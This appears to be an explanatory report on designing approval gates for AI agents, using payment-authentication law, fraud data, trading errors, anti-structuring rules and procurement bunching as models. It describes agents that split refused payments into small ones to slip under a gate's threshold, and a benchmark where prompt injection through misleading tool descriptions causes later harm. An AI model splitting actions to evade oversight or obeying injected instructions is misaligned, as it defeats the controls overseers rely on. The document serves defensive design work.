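European law is closer to Anthropic's position than to a rule that people must approve every action. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

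According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the duty, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. They must also be able to intervene and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

Article 14 requires dual control only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

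These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Article 14 would cover a bank's agent that decides on personal loans, but probably not the trading company's invoice agent. The bank would have to give its overseers the means to notice and reverse a bad decision, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of bad decisions that they must catch. Mitchell and colleagues criticise such frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do without considering whether they realistically can.

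## Payment controls: graded authentication and its results

Unlike Article 14, European payment law loosens or tightens a gate according to how much harm gets through. Since September 2019, banks have been able to skip the approval step for online payments they consider low-risk, but only while their fraud rate stays below a fixed ceiling. The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which binds payment service providers (banks, card issuers and other companies that handle payments).

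### Two factors and a single-use code

By default, a customer who pays online must pass strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three kinds of factor: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. The factors must be independent, so that learning the password doesn't help a thief control the phone. After five failed attempts in a row, the provider must block further attempts, at least temporarily.

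A successful check produces a code that works once. The provider must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code is valid only for that amount and payee.

Batch payments get weaker protection. A company can approve payments to several suppliers with one code, which has to match the total and the list of payees but not each amount. If the trading company's finance manager approved a batch of 30 invoices and someone then moved €20,000 from one listed supplier to another, the code alone wouldn't reveal the change.

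Two-factor authentication is also not dual control, because one person supplies both factors. The factors are good evidence of who approved the payment, but a customer who has misunderstood the payment will pass the check as easily as one who understands it.

### Payments that can skip the check

The regulation lets providers waive the check for several kinds of payment. A provider can still ask whenever it wants to. These are the main exemptions:

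| Payment | Limit per payment | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Small online payment | €30 | Earlier payments since the last check total no more than €100, or number no more than five |
| Contactless payment in a shop | €50 | Earlier contactless payments total no more than €150, or there have been no more than five in a row |
| Online payment that the provider rates as low-risk | €100, €250 or €500 | The provider's fraud rate is low enough, and nothing about the payment looks suspicious |
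| Payment to someone on the customer's trusted list | None | The customer passes the check when changing the list |
| Repeated payment of the same amount to the same payee | None | The customer passes the check for the first one |

The cumulative limits on small online payments allow slightly more than they seem to, because both counters count only earlier payments. Under the €100 counter, a thief with stolen card details could make four payments of €30, because the first three total only €90. Under the five-payment counter, the thief could make six, worth €180. A provider needs to satisfy only one of the counters, so this exemption can expose at most €180 before the customer has to pass the check again.

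The low-risk exemption has no such counter. A thief could make one €400 payment after another, and the only obstacle would be the provider's own analysis. That analysis has to look for signs such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device or a payee in a high-risk place.

A trusted list is a standing permission with no maximum amount. If a fraudster persuades a customer to add an account to the list, the provider may let every later payment to that account through without a check. Criminals exploit these lists by coercing victims, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*.

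### A tier that the provider can lose

The maximum size of a low-risk payment depends on the provider's fraud rate, which is the value of its fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all its online payments of that type over 90 days. Money that the provider later recovers still counts as fraud.

| Largest payment that can skip the check | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
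|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

For example, a card issuer that loses €5 to fraud in every €10,000 has a fraud rate of 0.05%. It can exempt low-risk payments up to €250 but has to check anything larger. If its rate rises above 0.06%, it must tell the authorities immediately. After two consecutive quarters above that ceiling, it loses the €250 tier until its rate is at or below the ceiling for one quarter. An auditor has to examine the figures every year.

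AWS's graduated design for agents also grants freedom based on a record, but it scores the agent's last 50 actions. The payment rules judge the provider that runs the gate by the money lost across all the payments it handled in three months. This gives the provider a direct reason not to exempt too many payments. However, a provider can exceed the ceiling for half a year before it has to stop, whereas AWS's agent loses its tier at once.

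The ceiling also applies to the average fraud rate across authenticated and exempt payments. A provider could exempt a fifth of its payments by value, have 0.05% fraud on them and none on the rest, and report an overall rate of 0.01%. It would keep the €500 tier for cards even though the fraud rate on its exempt payments was five times the ceiling. A company that adapted this rule for agents should calculate the rate for unreviewed actions separately.

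### Fraud in 2024

The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) publish joint figures on payment fraud in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024 but stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments, or €1 in every €50,000 (EBA, 2025).

Cards and credit transfers, in which the payer's bank sends money straight to another account, have quite different problems:

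| | Card payments | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in 2024 | About €1.3 billion | €2.2 billion or €2.5 billion |
| Share with strong authentication | About 40% | About 77% by value |
| Main type of fraud | A thief pays with a stolen card or stolen details | A fraudster tricks the payer into sending the money |
| Less fraud with strong authentication? | Clearly | Less clearly |

The law firm A&O Shearman has published two figures for credit transfer losses. Its *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* gives €2.5 billion, while its *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025) gives €2.2 billion. By either figure, credit transfers account for more than half of all the money lost.

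Credit transfers still lose much less to fraud per euro than card payments do. In the first half of 2023, fraud took 0.001% of the value of credit transfers and 0.031% of the value of card payments, according to Risk & Compliance's *ECB and EBA publish joint report on payment fraud*.

The ECB attributes more than half of credit-transfer fraud by value, or at least €1.1 billion a year, to manipulation of the payer. The pattern held in nearly every country that reported figures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025).

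Strong authentication can't do much about this kind of fraud. The screen shows the customer the correct amount and account, and they supply both factors and get a valid code because they believe the account belongs to their bank or a builder they have hired. The signers at Bybit were similarly deceived, but by a screen that showed false information.

### Why the two groups can't be compared directly

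Authenticated card payments have less fraud than unauthenticated ones, but that difference doesn't measure how much fraud authentication prevents, because providers choose to exempt payments that look safe.

Suppose a provider handles €1 billion of payments and the check prevents exactly half of all fraud wherever it applies:

| | Value of payments | Fraud rate with no check | Provider's decision | Fraud rate it reports |
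|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk payments | €800 million | 0.01% | Exempt | 0.01% |
| High-risk payments | €200 million | 0.10% | Authenticate | 0.05% |

The check has saved €100,000, but the authenticated payments still have five times the fraud rate of the exempt ones. Someone who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that authentication causes fraud. A similar effect may be present in the real data. Silent Eight's *The Joint EBA-ECB 2025 Payment Fraud Report* reports that fraud rates were higher for some authenticated payments, even though authentication lowers fraud overall.

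The groups also contain different kinds of payment. According to European Business Magazine, 79% of the card payments made without strong authentication in 2024 were small contactless ones. A thief needs the physical card or phone to make these, whereas an online purchase can be made with stolen card details.

Comparing fraud by geography avoids part of the problem. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the payee was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require strong authentication and merchants often don't use it. The figure excludes the UK, which has similar rules. Many of the missing checks are therefore due to the difference in law rather than a provider's assessment of the risk. But foreign merchants differ in other ways, and criminals have good reason to use stolen European cards where they won't need a second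 factor. If Europe's rules mainly push thieves towards foreign shops, the factor of 17 overstates how much fraud the rules prevent.

A provider could measure the effect by authenticating a random sample of the payments it would otherwise exempt. Companies with an approval gate for agents face the same difficulty, since they send a person only the actions that already looked dangerous. They could send a random sample of routine actions to an attentive reviewer and count the harmful ones.

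### Who pays when the customer approved

EU law treats a payment the customer never approved very differently from one a fraudster persuaded them to make. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) concerns an unapproved payment. A bank customer in Poland was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details there, and the thief used them to transfer about €700.

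A bank refused to refund a customer for an unauthorised payment because it considered her grossly negligent. In October 2026, the court ruled that a bank must refund such a payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. The bank can try to recover the money from the customer afterwards, but it has to prove the negligence.

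If the thief had persuaded her to send the €700 herself, the payment would usually have counted as authorised, and she would have had no such right to a refund. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud, according to A&O Shearman. The refund rules probably help explain this, since banks had less to gain from preventing losses that their customers bore.

### What the new regulation changes

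A new Payment Services Regulation, which is not yet law, would shift some of these losses to the banks. The EU's member states adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so in late 2028 at the earliest.

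Several of its rules concern approvals that a customer gives under deception or pressure:

- **Impersonation:** A bank must refund a consumer whom a fraudster tricked by posing as that bank through its own apparent phone number, email address or other channel. A fraudster who poses as a relative or a police officer doesn't trigger this right.
- **Names:** Banks must check that the payee's name matches the account number before every credit transfer. Those in the euro area have had to do this for euro transfers since October 2025.
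- **Spending limits:** Customers can cap each payment or their total over a period. If they raise a cap by app or phone, the new cap takes effect after four hours by default. They can shorten or remove the delay, but that change has to wait out the existing delay too.

The delay stops a fraudster on the phone from getting the customer to raise the cap and empty the account in one call, as it does with a digital wallet's limits.

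The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final compromise text of the regulation, also requires the payer's payment provider to analyse each payment for fraud before carrying it out, and the payee's provider to do so before releasing the money. If the payer's provider can't show that both did so, it must refund the payment unless the payer acted fraudulently. Providers will have to report how many refunds they refused and why, which should make the published fraud figures more informative.

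Strong authentication remains, and more actions trigger it. The law firm Freshfields lists changes to spending limits and contact details among the new triggers. The exemption amounts could also change. Parliament's 2024 version, in Better Regulation's *Article 89 Regulatory technical standards on authentication, communication and transaction monitoring mechanisms* (2024), assigns the EBA to draft new exemptions. The current rules remain in force until the new ones apply.

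### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Bank employees also approve things they have misunderstood, sometimes for far larger sums. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares but typed that figure into the field for the number of units instead of the one for the value, according to The TRADE's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*. The software built a basket of 349 European stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

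Global Trading's *FCA fines Citi £27.8m for systems and controls failures* gives the amounts at each stage:

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Citigroup's controls blocked | $255 billion |
| A trading algorithm received | $189 billion |
| The algorithm sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's system had hard blocks, which stopped an order outright, and soft blocks, which produced a warning that the trader could override. On this occasion, the system put 711 messages of both kinds into a single pop-up, which showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode the alert without scrolling, which the system allowed.

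The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that Citigroup had no hard block that would have rejected the basket as a whole, according to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in 'fat-finger' error*. The FCA also criticised the design of the pop-up, found that the firm's live monitoring escalated alerts too slowly, and fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a further £33.88 million fine for failures that included poor risk management and inadequate controls on algorithmic trading.

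Citigroup's limits removed more than half of the order, but the remainder was over 3,000 times the size of the intended sale. A hard limit on the order's total value would have been simpler and much more effective. Even a limit of $5.8 billion, 100 times the intended sale, would have blocked the entire order, which was 76 times that limit.

Forcing the trader to scroll through all 711 messages might not have helped. Akhawe and Felt found that extra clicks hardly changed how people responded to browser warnings, and few people would read hundreds of lines in the middle of a trade. One line giving the order's total value would have been harder to miss.

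The algorithm limited the damage by selling slowly. It was designed to sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day, so when the trader cancelled, it had sold less than 1% of the shares it had received. Cancelling would have been useless if it had sold them all at once.

### Citibank's Revlon payment

The trader at Citigroup overrode the warnings alone. Two years earlier, the group's banking arm, Citibank, had made a mistake of similar size on a payment that three people had approved.

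Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020, it meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead, it used its own money to send them nearly $1 billion, the loan's entire outstanding principal, as Herrick's *Revlon Lenders Must Return $500 Million Mistaken Wire Transfer to Citibank N.A* recounts.

Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* describes how the software contributed. In Citibank's loan program, Flexcube, the easiest way to pay the interest was to record the whole loan as paid off and direct the principal to an internal account, so that it never left the bank. But Flexcube automatically sent every payment to the outside recipient unless staff overrode this default. Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to approve the payment, and all three believed they had overridden the default.

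The trial court found that the staff had to fill in three fields to keep the principal inside the bank, but filled in only the one labelled "principal". Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, without stating the amount. The warning looked correct because the interest was supposed to leave.

Three independent reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together miss only 0.8%, but these three misunderstood the field in the same way, so the second and third added almost nothing. Stating the consequence, as in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, is a better remedy than adding reviewers. The approval screen could have shown that almost $1 billion was about to go to outside lenders. The software could also have compared that amount with the $7.8 million the staff intended to pay and stopped a payment more than 100 times larger.

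Citibank noticed the error the next day, but holders of about $500 million refused to return the money. In 2021, the trial court ruled that they could keep it. The Second Circuit set that decision aside in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), and Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. The two courts disagreed about whether the payment was reversible. A gate that assigns bank transfers a fixed reversibility score can't capture that uncertainty, so it should treat a large transfer as permanent.

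### What agents' actions lack

The trading company can apply most of these rules directly to its agent's payments, but other actions are harder to govern in this way.

Payments are all measured in money, so a provider can add €30 to €90 and compare the total with a €100 limit. Nobody knows how to add the harm from a deleted backup to the harm from a leaked price list. A company can set separate limits on actions it can count, such as emails sent or records deleted, but these limits don't account for how one kind of action can make another more harmful. For example, deleting a set of backups may do no damage until the agent also overwrites the live database.

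Payment fraud is also usually detected, because customers notice missing money and complain. That gives providers a fraud rate to compare with the ceiling. A company may never learn that its agent sent confidential data to the wrong person, so a low rate of reported harm could mean either a safe agent or undetected leaks. Even if the company detected every harmful action, it would need about 30,000 consecutive actions without harm to be 95% confident that the agent's rate is below a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. An agent that handles routine edits might reach that number in weeks, but one that signs contracts never will.

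The law also determines who bears payment losses, though the division is sometimes harsh on customers. Liability for losses caused by AI agents is unsettled, even when the action is a payment. At a US House of Representatives hearing on 2 December 2026, members asked who should pay when an agent exceeds its authority, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026). The payments company FIS told them to look to existing payment rules. Those rules depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, which is hard to decide when the customer authorised an agent to shop and it bought the wrong thing. They do not address other losses, such as a deleted database. Until contracts or courts settle who pays, the companies that design approval gates may not bear the losses when the gates fail.

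## Splitting a large action into small ones

A gate that checks each action separately can stop a large action but let it through when it is split into small ones. If the trading company's agent may pay up to €1,000 without approval, it can make twelve payments of €900 in one day, €10,800 in total, without asking anyone. The usual remedy is to limit the running total, and European payment law also applies such a limit to small online payments. But a limit of €1,000 a day also interrupts an honest user who needs to make two payments of €600.

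| Rule | Twelve payments of €900 | Two honest payments of €600 |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 per payment | All pass | Both pass |
| €1,000 in total per day | The second needs approval | The second needs approval |
| €1,000 per payment and €2,500 in total per day | The third needs approval | Both pass |

The third rule avoids the false block but raises the amount that can leave without approval from €1,000 to €2,500 a day. The company can use its own records to choose a suitable limit. If routine payments total less than €2,500 on 19 working days out of 20, the daily limit adds approval requests on only about one day a month.

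### Why money is the easy case

Losses from payments add up in euros, but the harm from other actions depends on how they combine:

- **Permissions:** An agent that can only add suppliers to a list can't spend anything, and an agent that can only pay listed suppliers is limited to accounts somebody else has checked. An agent with both permissions has neither restriction.
- **Disclosures:** A department's average salary doesn't reveal what any one person earns. Two averages, from before and after someone leaves, can reveal that person's salary.
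- **Code changes:** One change renames a column in a database, and another adds a report that uses the old name. Each works alone, but together they produce a broken report.

Steps that are each acceptable can add up to a result the company's rules prohibit. Counting the steps doesn't solve this, since most pairs of permissions or code changes are harmless. A count can also overstate the harm, because sending the same file to the same person twice, for example, discloses nothing new.

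The questionnaire by Liu and colleagues includes a score for "aggregation risk", meaning harm through accumulation. An agent gets the highest score if it can combine information across sessions or infer new facts from it, and that score alone puts the agent in the top tier. A company can use the score to learn that the problem exists, but not to identify which of a thousand actions would complete the harm, because the score describes the whole agent.

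### The $10,000 rule for cash

US banks have dealt with splitting for decades. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, they must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. This gives some customers a reason to stay below the threshold, as an approval gate would, although the report doesn't stop the transaction.

Two rules deal with splitting. Under the first, which eCFR's *Aggregation* sets out, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 paid in, or more than $10,000 taken out, in one business day. The total covers all the bank's branches in the country, and weekend deposits count towards the next business day. Deposits of $6,000 on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday therefore trigger a report, while the same deposits on Monday and Tuesday don't.

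The second rule covers cases the arithmetic misses. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" a reporting requirement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

Structuring can involve any amount, over any number of days and at any number of banks, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), guidance from the US Treasury's financial-crime office and four other regulators. The Monday and Tuesday deposits are therefore illegal if the customer chose the amounts to avoid a report, and legal otherwise. This second rule covers more cases than the first but is harder to apply, because someone has to work out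 what the customer intended.

### Seizures based on a pattern

Investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, often inferred intent from the deposits themselves. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a random sample of their civil seizures from 2012 to 2014 in TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The auditors could determine the source of the money in 278 investigations:

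| What the auditors found | Investigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal money or another illegal activity | 26 | 9% |
| Lawful money, but a tax violation | 21 | 8% |
| Lawful money and no violation except the alleged structuring | 231 | 83% |

Owners in the last group forfeited $17.1 million. Most of the lawful money belonged to businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. A shop that takes in about $9,500 a day and deposits it every evening will unintentionally produce a suspicious pattern.

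The investigators usually interviewed the owners only after seizing the money. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, and in 43 of these, TIGTA found no evidence that anyone had considered the explanations.

Some of the 231 owners may have been guilty of structuring, because they may have kept their deposits small on purpose to avoid the paperwork. According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, Richard Weber, who led the IRS's criminal investigators, replied that the law doesn't distinguish between legal and illegal money, which is correct. But the reports exist to help find other crimes, and the auditors found no other crime in five out of six of these seizures. The figures can't provide a false-block rate because they cover only the customers whose money the investigators seized, not everyone with similar deposits.

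In October 2014, the IRS stopped seizing lawful money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Congress wrote a similar limit into the Taxpayer First Act, which the president signed on 1 July 2019, according to JD Supra. The IRS can now seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime. The agency must also notify the owner within 30 days, as Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* explains.

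FinCEN now tells banks that transactions near $10,000 don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The Treasury is also considering higher thresholds and rules that account for how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

An approval gate can act on weaker evidence than an investigator should, because its mistakes do less harm. Holding a payment while a colleague looks at it delays it by a few minutes, whereas seizing a restaurant's bank balance could force the restaurant to close. The trading company can therefore let a suspicious pattern trigger a question, but it shouldn't cancel payments or lock an employee's account before somebody has heard the explanation.

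### Contracts just below a threshold

Public officials also have reasons to stay below thresholds. Economists look for bunching, an unusually large number of contracts just under a threshold. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) measured bunching in the Czech Republic, where a reform in July 2006 created new thresholds.

Before the reform, public bodies had to let any firm compete for a contract. Afterwards, they could choose at least five firms to invite if they expected the project to cost less than a set amount, which was 20 million koruna (about $1 million) for construction. The public bodies estimated the cost themselves, and nobody enforced the standards for doing so. An earlier version of the study, in Palguta (2016), explains how the two economists measured bunching:

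1. They sorted the contracts into bands by estimated cost, each 250,000 koruna wide.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of contracts per band, leaving out the three bands just below the threshold.
3. They counted how many more contracts those three bands contained than the curve predicted.

Construction had 581 extra contracts, over nine times as many as the curve predicted for a single band. But officials like round numbers, so some contracts would have clustered near 20 million koruna anyway. The economists therefore also compared each band before and after the reform, which gave smaller estimates that they consider more reliable.

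| | Construction | Goods | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra contracts in the three bands, compared with the curve | 581 | 282 | 501 |
| Increase in the band just below the threshold after the reform | 156% | 113% | 182% |

The extra contracts made up 11% of all contracts that officials awarded under the new procedure. Bunching was weakest for goods, probably because anyone can compare a computer's price with what shops charge, while the right price for a consulting project is harder to check.

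The bunching appeared within months of the reform, which is strong evidence that officials adjusted the estimates to fit the threshold. It isn't direct evidence of splitting, because dividing a project in two, making it smaller and writing down a lower figure would all look the same in the data. The motive is also uncertain. The manipulated contracts went more often to firms with hidden owners, which suggests favouritism in some cases, but other officials may only have wanted a quicker procedure.

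Bunching also depends on who is in charge. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial bunching in Italian public works under administrations led by appointed officials, but not under those led by elected ones.

The Czech officials who estimated a project's cost also had more freedom when the estimate was low. An approval gate has the same weakness if the agent estimates the consequences of its own actions, as Dayos's agent does when it judges how complex a request is. The gate should take the amount from the tool call and, where it can, check it against an independent source.

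A company can also look for bunching in its own logs. If its agent makes many payments between €950 and €1,000 and few between €1,000 and €1,050, someone should find out why. The method needs a lot of payments, and it can't show which ones are suspicious. The economists estimated that about a quarter of the construction contracts in the three bands would have been there without any manipulation. The method would also miss a large payment divided into pieces far below the limit.

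### Deliberate splitting and ordinary steps

Agents do almost all their work in steps, so a gate can't treat a series of small actions as suspicious in itself. Twelve payments of €900 could settle one forged invoice in parts, or twelve genuine invoices from different suppliers.

The cash law has to ask about purpose because it punishes people. A gate only has to decide whether a review is worthwhile, and that depends on whether the steps share a possible mistake. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that one invoice in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer catches 80% of harmful ones, and a review costs €2:

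| | Reviews needed | Expected loss that each review prevents | Worth €2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invoice for €10,800, paid in twelve parts | 1 | €8.64 | Yes |
| Twelve unrelated invoices for €900 | 12 | €0.72 | No |

Splitting a €10,800 invoice into twelve €900 invoices leaves the total at risk unchanged, but one check then protects only €900 instead of the full amount. The gate should therefore treat steps as a single action when they depend on the same invoice, recipient or instruction. This works whether a thief split the payment, the agent split it to get the job done, or the supplier asked for instalments.

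Auditors of company purchasing cards look for similar signs, such as purchases from the same seller on the same day that together exceed the card's limit. Some of these purchases are honest, such as a second order from a buyer who forgot something, so the auditor has to ask for the reason.

The order of events can also help a gate detect splitting. If a gate refuses a payment of €10,800 and the agent then proposes twelve payments of €900 to the same account, the gate should treat them as another attempt at the refused payment. This requires a record of what the refused action would have achieved, because a rule that blocks only the exact tool call won't match the smaller ones.

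### Running totals

Anyone setting a cumulative limit has to decide which actions to add together. The two main choices are to group them by principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent works for, or by resource, such as a bank account or a database.

| Running total for each | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Agent | Several agents working for the same person |
| Principal | Several people whose agents pay the same supplier |
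| Recipient | One recipient with several accounts |
| Bank account that pays | Payments from the company's other accounts |

The company can use several totals at once, but each one adds false blocks. With a single limit on the company's bank account, one busy employee could use up the day's allowance and leave colleagues waiting for approval. A separate limit for each employee avoids this, but ten employees with limits of €2,500 each can together send €25,000 a day without approval.

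A system that keeps a running total of payments has to include every payment. FinCEN once answered a question about a customer who took cash to two outlets of the same money-transfer business on one day. Only the business knew about both transactions, so only the business could add them up. A company whose agents run in separate products has the same problem if each product keeps its own total. It should put the limit where all the payments come together, such as at the bank.

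The total also has to include payments still in progress. If the gate updates the total only after a payment is complete, and two agents each propose a €900 payment at the same moment, the gate will allow both despite a €1,000 limit. The gate should reserve the amount when it allows the payment and release it if the payment fails.

A daily limit that resets at midnight lets an agent send up to twice that amount within a few hours. A limit on the total over the past 24 hours prevents this, but neither limit stops slow losses. An agent that stays just under €2,500 a day can send about €75,000 in a month, so the company also needs a monthly limit.

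Separate limits on other actions, such as the number of emails sent, can't detect the two salary averages, which are only two disclosures.

### Judging the whole sequence

An approver that reads the full record of a run could notice combinations that don't show up in any total. For example, it could see that the agent had received permission to add suppliers before it asked for permission to pay them.

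Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex*, tested how well language models judge complete runs. They created artificial records of safe and unsafe runs for OpenClaw, which runs general-purpose agents, and OpenAI's Codex. In some unsafe runs, the danger enters early, for instance through a misleading tool description, but does harm only at a much later step.

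The researchers report how many unsafe runs each model caught and its overall accuracy, which together imply how many safe runs it wrongly flagged:

| Model | Unsafe runs caught: OpenClaw | Unsafe runs caught: Codex | Safe runs flagged: OpenClaw | Safe runs flagged: Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 93% | 92% | 21% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88% | 79% | 22% | 26% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 60% | 34% | 5% | 5% |
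| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 99% | 99% | 90% |

Llama-3.1-8B caught 99% of the unsafe Codex runs, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Llama Guard, Meta's filter for chatbot conversations, rarely flagged safe runs but missed two-thirds of the unsafe Codex ones. AgentDoG, a small model that Yang and colleagues' own research group adapted to judge agents' runs, did best overall. It may have had an advantage because it more closely matches how the group defines and labels danger.

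Even AgentDoG flags too many safe runs to be the only gate. If 10 of 10,000 runs were unsafe and its Codex error rates held, it would catch about 9 of them but also flag nearly 2,800 safe ones. A company could use it to choose runs for a second, more careful check, or apply it only before actions in the top tier.

The benchmark's task is also easier than a gate's, because the model judges a finished run, while a gate has to decide before the last step, when the harm may not be visible yet. And the unsafe runs cover many kinds of danger, including prompt injection and careless commands, so the catch rates don't measure how well the models detect splitting. Caper's developers didn't test it against split changes either.

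A record of one run also leaves out earlier sessions and the actions of other agents. Including them would give the approver more to read and expose more of the company's private data. For agents that work on the same accounts for months, the approver would need a summary of past actions, which might omit an important step.

### Tracking where sensitive data has gone

For disclosures, a gate can track the data instead of interpreting the agent's behaviour. The company labels its sensitive files, and the system passes each label on to anything the agent produces from them. If the agent reads the payroll file and writes a summary, the summary is labelled "payroll" too. When the agent tries to email it outside the company, the label makes the gate require stronger approval, however many harmless steps came in between.

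It is hard to tell what information the agent used. A language model can draw on anything it has read in a session, so the safest rule is to label everything it writes after opening the payroll file. But a later request to order printer paper might then carry the payroll label, and approvers would have to review harmless messages. Labeling only copied text produces fewer approval requests but misses a salary that the agent has put into its own words.

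The company can reduce the problem by starting a new session for each task, so that labels from the payroll work don't reach the paper order. It can also let a trusted program remove a label after a specific check, such as confirming that a report contains only totals for large departments.

Labels also disappear when data leaves the system that tracks them, such as when an employee retypes a figure into a chat. And they can't protect facts that are sensitive only in combination. If nobody labelled the two salary averages, the system has no label to pass on when they are combined.

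### Approving a plan and enforcing it

An approver can judge the total more easily if the agent presents all the steps before it starts. For the monthly invoices, the plan would list twelve suppliers with their accounts and amounts, and a total of €10,800. The approver answers one request instead of twelve, and the gate then compares each payment with the list. Any payment that doesn't match the list goes back to the approver.

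The gate must compare each action with the approved plan, because even a carefully reviewed plan gives no protection if the agent can depart from it partway through. The gate should also mark each approved step as used, so that the agent can't pay the same supplier twice under one approval.

Approving a plan of small steps works best when the agent knows the steps in advance. An agent looking for the cause of a software fault can't list its changes before finding it. The company must then choose between a detailed plan that needs frequent new approvals and a vague one, such as "fix the login page", that permits almost anything. A reasonable compromise is to approve limits instead of steps. The plan might allow changes to the login page's own files but require a new approval before the agent touches the customer database or puts the change into use.

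A gate that enforces a plan can't detect a mistake in the plan itself. If an approved plan to pay twelve invoices includes a forged one, the gate will let the agent pay it. The approver may also read a list of twelve payments less carefully than a request for one.

### Random review below the threshold

A company can also send a random share of small actions to a reviewer. Unlike with a fixed threshold, splitting an action then makes it more likely to reach the reviewer, because each extra piece is another chance to be selected.

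| Share of small payments reviewed | Chance of reviewing a single payment | Chance of reviewing at least one of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 22% |
| 5% | 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 10% | 72% |

If the gate selects 5% of small payments for review, a company that makes 1,000 of them a month would have to review 50, at a cost of about €100. The gate should select payments after the agent proposes them, so that neither the agent nor its user can predict which ones will be reviewed.

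A reviewer can miss a harmful payment even when it is selected for review. A €900 payment looks normal by itself, so the reviewer has to see other recent payments to the same recipient. If reviewers with that information catch only 80% of the harmful payments they review, the chance of catching at least one of the twelve falls from 46% to 39%.

Random review may also catch the problem too late. If the company reviews 5% of payments, nearly nine of the twelve would go out on average, even if the reviewer never misses anything and stops all the remaining payments. A daily limit of €2,500 would let only two through. Random review is therefore a poor substitute for a running total when the actions are payments. It is more useful for permissions, disclosures and code changes, which may have no meaningful total to limit, provided that the reviewer also examines the steps before the selected one.

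## Software deployment permissions: records and incidents

Software companies have long had to decide who may change a running system. When a change takes a website down, engineers usually trace the outage back to it. Companies can therefore compare the effects predicted at the approval gate with the actual effects, which is rarely possible for agent actions other than software changes.

### Three places for a gate

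Suppose a programmer changes the trading company's invoice software. The change can wait for approval at two points, and a third gate covers work that bypasses both:

| Gate | What the approver decides | What the gate can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Whether a change to the source code is sound | Commands typed directly into the live system |
| Release gate | Whether a finished program may go into use | Commands typed directly into the live system |
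| Production access | Whether someone may act on the live system | Faults in code that others have already approved |

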